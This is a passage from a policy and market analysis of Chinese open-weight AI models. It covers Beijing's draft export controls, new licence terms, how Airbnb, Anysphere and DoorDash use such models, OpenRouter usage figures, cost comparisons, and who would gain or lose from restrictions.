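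Chinese legal experts outlined one possible system at a roundtable in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, and more advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive models would stay unpublished or be restricted to users in China.

In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping said that countries should encourage open source. His next point was to keep AI secure and controllable. Some observers took the first point as a decision in favour of open weights, but Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two goals.

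On 16 October the ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and require a licence for the other 26. The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of AI agents built for defence, critical infrastructure and core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

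Reports differ on which other models would need a licence. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), they are models that were trained on "important data" and that either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top 10 on measures such as performance and usage. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists the data and the technical thresholds as separate grounds for requiring a licence, and adds a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If the first account is right, a developer could avoid needing a licence by not training its model on important data.

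The parameter threshold is better suited to Chinese models than a compute threshold. Kimi K3 would exceed it, even though its training compute was far below 10^26 FLOP by the earlier estimate.

The draft has large exceptions for open technology. A ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Exports for open-source development would get an automatic licence, so a company could proceed as soon as it registered. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

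The first release abroad of weights that are not yet public would probably count as an export and need the automatic licence, so the developer would have to tell the government beforehand. That is a small burden as long as the licence is automatic, but it would give officials a way to block releases later. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear how the fast procedure would work, and that compliance could delay or prevent deals with foreign cloud companies.

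One part of the plan took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including when they license them abroad. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the register is likely to help officials decide what the final rules should cover. The requirement has not stopped leading releases, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The comment period ended on 15 November, and no final list appears to have followed by early December.

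In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the draft as Beijing showing that it could cut off the supply of open models, though it has no plan to do so now. The draft's exceptions support that reading. Kendra Schaefer, a researcher at the consultancy Trivium, thinks only a major security incident could change the government's mind about open releases.

### New terms in Chinese licences

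Chinese developers have themselves begun to limit commercial use. The House chairmen say that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and they treat this as the start of a "monetization phase" in a state-backed strategy. The clearest example is Kimi K3's condition for large hosting companies. However, a need for revenue explains that condition equally well, and Tencent moved in the opposite direction when it released Hy3 under Apache 2.0.

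The effect on most customers is indirect. If Moonshot charged hosts or refused some of them, customers who rent access would have fewer suppliers and probably pay higher prices. People who already have an older version under a permissive licence can keep using it on the old terms.

The new licences could also give officials in Beijing control over more of a developer's business as it relies more on private agreements. Under Beijing's rules, an agreement between Moonshot and an American cloud company looks much more like licensing technology abroad than a public download does.

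### Limiting buyers and limiting suppliers

If the United States banned agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, attackers, foreign companies and most American firms could still download them. A later government could also lift the ban and restore access, because the files would still exist.

If China limited the publication of model weights, everyone could keep the models they already had, but no one outside China, including banks, universities and criminals, could get the weights of new ones. Foreign customers might still be able to use new models through a Chinese company's service, but they would have to send it their data and could not modify the weights.

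A Chinese limit could do more harm to third countries. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects in the index that disclose how they build their models, 23 base at least some of them on existing open weights. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, though the 23 projects do not necessarily use Chinese ones. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* accordingly treats Beijing's draft as a question of AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to run AI that it controls.

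Raschka's figures give a rough idea of the loss. If Chinese releases stopped, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag behind the closed models would grow from 93 days in early December to 177 days, the lag of Amazon's Ergo, by late February 2027. After that, a government that had built on Kimi would be left with an aging model unless American or European developers published a better one. If it switched to that model, it would have to repeat its fine-tuning.

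American limits would affect other countries mainly through trade. An Indian software company that sells to a US agency would have to keep banned models out of that product, and might find it simpler to drop them everywhere. The chairmen also want common standards with allies, some of which already have their own restrictions. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

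The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that uncritically adopting Chinese open-weight models replaces one dependency with another. A European government can reduce that risk by storing its own copies of the weights and its fine-tuning data, so its services can keep running while it switches to another base model.

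## What customers use open-weight models for and what they would lose

Before proposing limits on Chinese models in November 2026, two House committees asked the American companies Airbnb, Anysphere (which makes the code editor Cursor) and DoorDash how they used those models. According to Uren (2026), all three said they choose models for performance, cost, flexibility and latency (the delay before an answer arrives). The committees picked these companies as illustrations, so the cases do not show how common such use is.

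### Airbnb's customer support

Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap" (Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). The company used 13 models, including some from OpenAI and Google. Chesky said then that it made little use of OpenAI's latest models in production because others were faster and cheaper (CIW's *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*). His remarks concern models older than today's. Airbnb later gave the House committees a second reason, that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight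 ones "full flexibility".

Airbnb's main precaution is to run the models on servers in the United States. The committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Airbnb has no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and has not paid any of them.

Airbnb could probably replace Qwen more easily than most companies could. It already works with many other models and says most of its AI activity relies on American ones. It would still have to fine-tune a new model on its support cases and test it before using it to answer guests.

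### Anysphere's coding model

Composer 2, which Anysphere built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, writes and edits code for Cursor's customers. According to Semafor, Anysphere said Composer 2 performed comparably to the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. Anysphere needed Kimi K2.5's weights to retrain it, and having its own model makes the company less dependent on OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell competing coding tools.

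Because Anysphere used Moonshot's Kimi model through Fireworks AI, customers' code did not have to pass through Moonshot's servers. But customers could not take their own precautions until they learned that Anysphere's model was built on a Chinese one.

To replace Kimi, Anysphere would have to repeat its own training on a different base model. In the earlier illustration, that training took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The computing would cost about $9 million at the 2024 price of roughly $100 million per 10^26 FLOP. This estimate is rough because the illustration used an assumed token count and computing has become cheaper.

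If Anysphere phases out Chinese models, it could switch to SpaceX's Grok models, which it has helped train (Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*). An independent start-up would need another company to publish suitable weights.

### DoorDash's many small uses

DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It counted every family on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). At that minimum, spending on all 25 would total only $125,000, so the count does not show that DoorDash relies heavily on each one.

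One known use is internal code review. In July 2026, DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang said the company had added Kimi K2.6 to its review system, which then performed better than it had with American models alone, according to 观察者网's *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026). This may be because models from different developers miss different mistakes.

DoorDash described its precautions in the most detail. It checks file hashes, treats the models' inputs and outputs as untrusted, uses several overlapping safeguards in case one fails, and accepts only secure file formats. Some older types of model file can run hidden code as soon as someone opens them. These precautions would make sense for an American model too.

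DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. If Congress banned the models DoorDash uses, a six-month transition period would therefore give the company enough time for even its slowest replacement.

American open-weight models were an option for all three companies. The Straits Times names Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam. Uren thinks the American models are not as good as the Chinese ones. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. Amazon released Ergo after the committees finished their report, so the gap may now be smaller.

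### Usage on OpenRouter

Much of the public data on model use comes from OpenRouter, an American marketplace where developers send requests to models from many companies. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on its platform fell from 55 per cent to 33 per cent between January and June 2026, according to Dawn.

The June shutdown of Anthropic's models cannot explain the whole fall, because the shift began months earlier. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) dates the rapid growth of Chinese open models from March. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Chinese models had led OpenRouter's weekly volume for 30 weeks in a row by 22 November, which means the run began in the week ending 3 May. At the beginning of June, the investor Tunguz found that open-weight models already produced 69.1 per cent of the tokens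 from models he could classify as open or closed.

In August, 60 per cent of token requests from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* gives the same percentage for Chinese models alone. The two figures probably cover different periods or groups of customers.

Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reports that Chinese models received about 48 per cent of requests in the week of 5 to 11 October. DeepSeek led with 24.5 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 18.6, Google with 17.8 and Z.ai with 13.4. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had 40.3 per cent. If that figure is comparable with the one for June, the three companies had regained some of their lost share.

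The October ranking by tokens looks worse for American companies. The top five models were all Chinese, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion of the week's 172 trillion tokens (Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked eighth.

Some comparisons based on this ranking are misleading. etnet's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%* (2026) reports that Chinese models processed 11.9 times as many tokens as American ones in the last week of November, but this counts only the nine models in the ranking, two of which were American. Those nine processed about 180 trillion of the week's 252 trillion tokens. The rest went to models below the cut-off, including every other American model.

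### What OpenRouter's data leave out

A company that runs Qwen on its own machines sends nothing through OpenRouter, so its use does not appear in OpenRouter's data. It does not show up in payments to developers either, because anyone can download the weights for free. The House report warns that OpenRouter's figures could therefore greatly understate the use of Chinese models.

But OpenRouter's data also leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or through a large cloud company. Any estimate for the whole market would have to correct for both omissions, so the data do not show whether open-weight models' share of that market is larger or smaller than their share on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's users are also unusual. As Tunguz points out, they can compare prices daily and send each request to a different model, so they switch more quickly than a company with a yearly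 contract.

Tokens are also a poor measure of spending. On 30 November, OpenRouter customers spent more on Google's models than on any other provider's, and the previous leader in spending was Anthropic, not DeepSeek (EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026)).

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Input tokens are the text a customer sends to a model, and output tokens are the text it returns. DeepSeek's leading model costs OpenRouter customers an average of about $0.0094 per million input tokens, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. The price is low partly because of caching, a discount for text the host has already processed. If all 100 trillion tokens the model processed in the last week of November had been input, customers would have paid about $940,000. Claude Opus 5.5 processed only 6.55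 trillion tokens, but they would have cost $2.6 million even if caching had cut its list price of $4 per million by 90 per cent.

Download counts include some of the self-hosted use that OpenRouter's data leave out. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over a year, according to Just Security. But one download can serve millions of requests or none.

### The price of a billion tokens

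Suppose a firm uses a model to summarise customers' calls and gets through a billion tokens a month, or about 750 million words. Almost all of them are input, so the example ignores output, which usually costs more per token. The firm's monthly bill is

(tokens ÷ 1,000,000) × price per million tokens

Dong-A Ilbo gives October list prices of $0.15 for DeepSeek's cheapest service, $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

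The firm could also run an open-weight model itself. The assumed costs are $2.50 an hour, or $1,825 a month, for each rented graphics chip, and $4,167 a month for a quarter of the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year.

| Option | Calculation | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's service | 1,000 × $0.15 | $150 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1,000 × $2 | $2,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,000 × $4 | $4,000 |
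| Small open-weight model on one rented chip | $1,825 + $4,167 | About $6,000 |
| Large open-weight model on eight rented chips | $14,600 + $4,167 | About $18,800 |

At this volume, self-hosting is the most expensive choice, because the firm pays for the chips and the engineer even when the model is idle. The cheap option is to buy access to an open-weight model from another company. A firm that does not want to send its data to DeepSeek can use an American host, though the price may differ.

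Hosting a model could cost less than using a closed one for a firm that produces as many summaries as Airbnb. If each of 250,000 daily summaries took 3,000 tokens, the firm would use 22.5 billion tokens in a 30-day month. GPT-6.1 Sol would cost $45,000 and Claude Opus 5.5 $90,000. The eight chips would still cost about $18,800, provided they could process an average of about 8,600 tokens a second. DeepSeek's hosted service would cost $3,375, so the firm would need a reason other than price, such as privacy or fine-tuning, to host a model itself rather than use a hosted open-weight model.

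### Whether American models cost 30 times more

The House report says that American models cost up to 30 times more per token than Chinese ones. At October list prices, Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 27 times as much as DeepSeek's cheapest service, and GPT-6.1 Sol about 13 times as much.

These ratios compare some of the most expensive American models with one of the cheapest Chinese ones. American companies also sell cheaper models than the two in the example. In November 2025, The Wire China's *Cheap and open source Chinese AI models are taking off* put the typical price of Chinese models at about a fifth of the American price.

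The price of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. If a cheap model takes three times as many tokens to finish a task, a 27-fold difference in price per token becomes a ninefold difference in price per task. Caching can make the gap look larger than it is. Dividing Claude's full list price by DeepSeek's average price after caching gives a ratio of more than 400, but Claude's customers can get caching discounts as well. "Up to 30 times" is therefore a fair description of the extreme case, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer would save. The House report did not estimate the cost of self-hosting.

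### Effects on closed-model prices

Customers of closed models could also benefit if competition from open-weight models pushed prices down. Dong-A Ilbo reports that American companies have responded to Chinese competition by releasing a wave of cheaper models. The analyst Andrew Curran told Dawn that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which a company can run on its own servers, was putting pressure on the leading laboratories' prices. But the same article says that closed AI keeps getting more expensive. Both can be true if laboratories add cheap models and charge more for their best ones.

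None of this proves that open weights caused the cheaper offers, because better chips and software lower costs for everyone and closed laboratories also compete with one another. A better test would compare what closed laboratories charge for tasks that open-weight models do well and for tasks they do badly.

Asplund estimates that OpenRouter's average revenue per token fell by about 60 per cent as Chinese models spread and token volume nearly tripled. This does not settle the question either, because the average falls when customers move to cheaper models, even if no company cuts a price.

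More than 40 providers offer DeepSeek's leading model on OpenRouter, and DonanımHaber attributes part of its low price to competition between them. Only the developer of a closed model and its chosen partners can sell access to it. A restriction that removed the most popular open-weight models would end the competition among their hosts.

Low prices may also help Chinese developers improve. In *Two Loops* (2026), the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which cheap models attract users, whose work leads to better models, which attract more users. American customers get better models this way but may also become more dependent on Chinese developers.

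### Why many customers do not switch

For a small user, the savings may not justify the work of switching. The firm using a billion tokens a month would save $3,850 a month by moving from Claude Opus 5.5 to DeepSeek's service. If the move took one engineer six months, it would cost $100,000 in salary, and the firm would need 26 months to recover that cost. A firm using 100 billion tokens a month would recover it in about eight days.

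Customers who host a model themselves also take on work and legal risk. *Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, explains that these customers become responsible for security, maintenance and monitoring. They may also lose protections that closed developers often include in their contracts, such as a promise to cover the cost of copyright claims over the model's outputs. Some open-weight licences also restrict uses such as training a competing model on those outputs.

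Quality still matters for the hardest tasks. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the music start-up Stems Labs, told Dawn that Anthropic's Fable had been a "game-changing model" for him. Its withdrawal led him to consider open models, but that does not mean they worked as well.

Many customers use both open-weight and closed models. Oren Michels, chief executive of Barndoor AI, said that large companies no longer buy from only one laboratory. Cooley describes open-weight models as a complement to leading closed models, useful for everyday tasks that do not need the most capable system. A company that uses both can switch more easily if a supplier raises its prices or a government removes a model.

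### Who would gain and lose from a restriction

No general American rule prevents private companies from using open-weight models, so the effects of a wider restriction are predictions.

Closed laboratories would gain most if a limit on publication covered open-weight models from every country. If it covered only Chinese models, some customers would turn to American open-weight publishers such as Amazon, Meta and Nvidia instead. Publishers whose models stayed below a legal threshold would also gain, because customers could still download their models.

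Large companies would lose less than small ones. Airbnb could easily afford the summaries in the earlier example, which would cost $90,000 a month even at Claude's list price. Its bigger loss would be the freedom to retrain the model. Large companies can also pay people to check licences, trace a model's origin and test a replacement, which could give them an advantage over smaller competitors that can't.

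Start-ups with high volumes and low prices would be among the biggest losers. A start-up that used 100 billion input tokens a month would pay $15,000 at DeepSeek's list price and $200,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A cheaper closed model would reduce the difference, but the start-up might still have to raise its prices or drop the product. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, thinks most American AI start-ups use Chinese open weights somewhere in their products, though this is an impression and not based on a count (*America's Open-Model Paradox*).

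Hosting companies would lose some of their most popular products. Developers of derivative models would lose the base for future versions. Qwen alone has more than 200,000 derivatives, according to Just Security.

A ban on commercial use of Chinese models could also hurt some American model developers. Sequoia Capital reports that Western laboratories use Chinese models to produce training data for their own models, so a ban could slow the development of the American alternatives it was meant to help.
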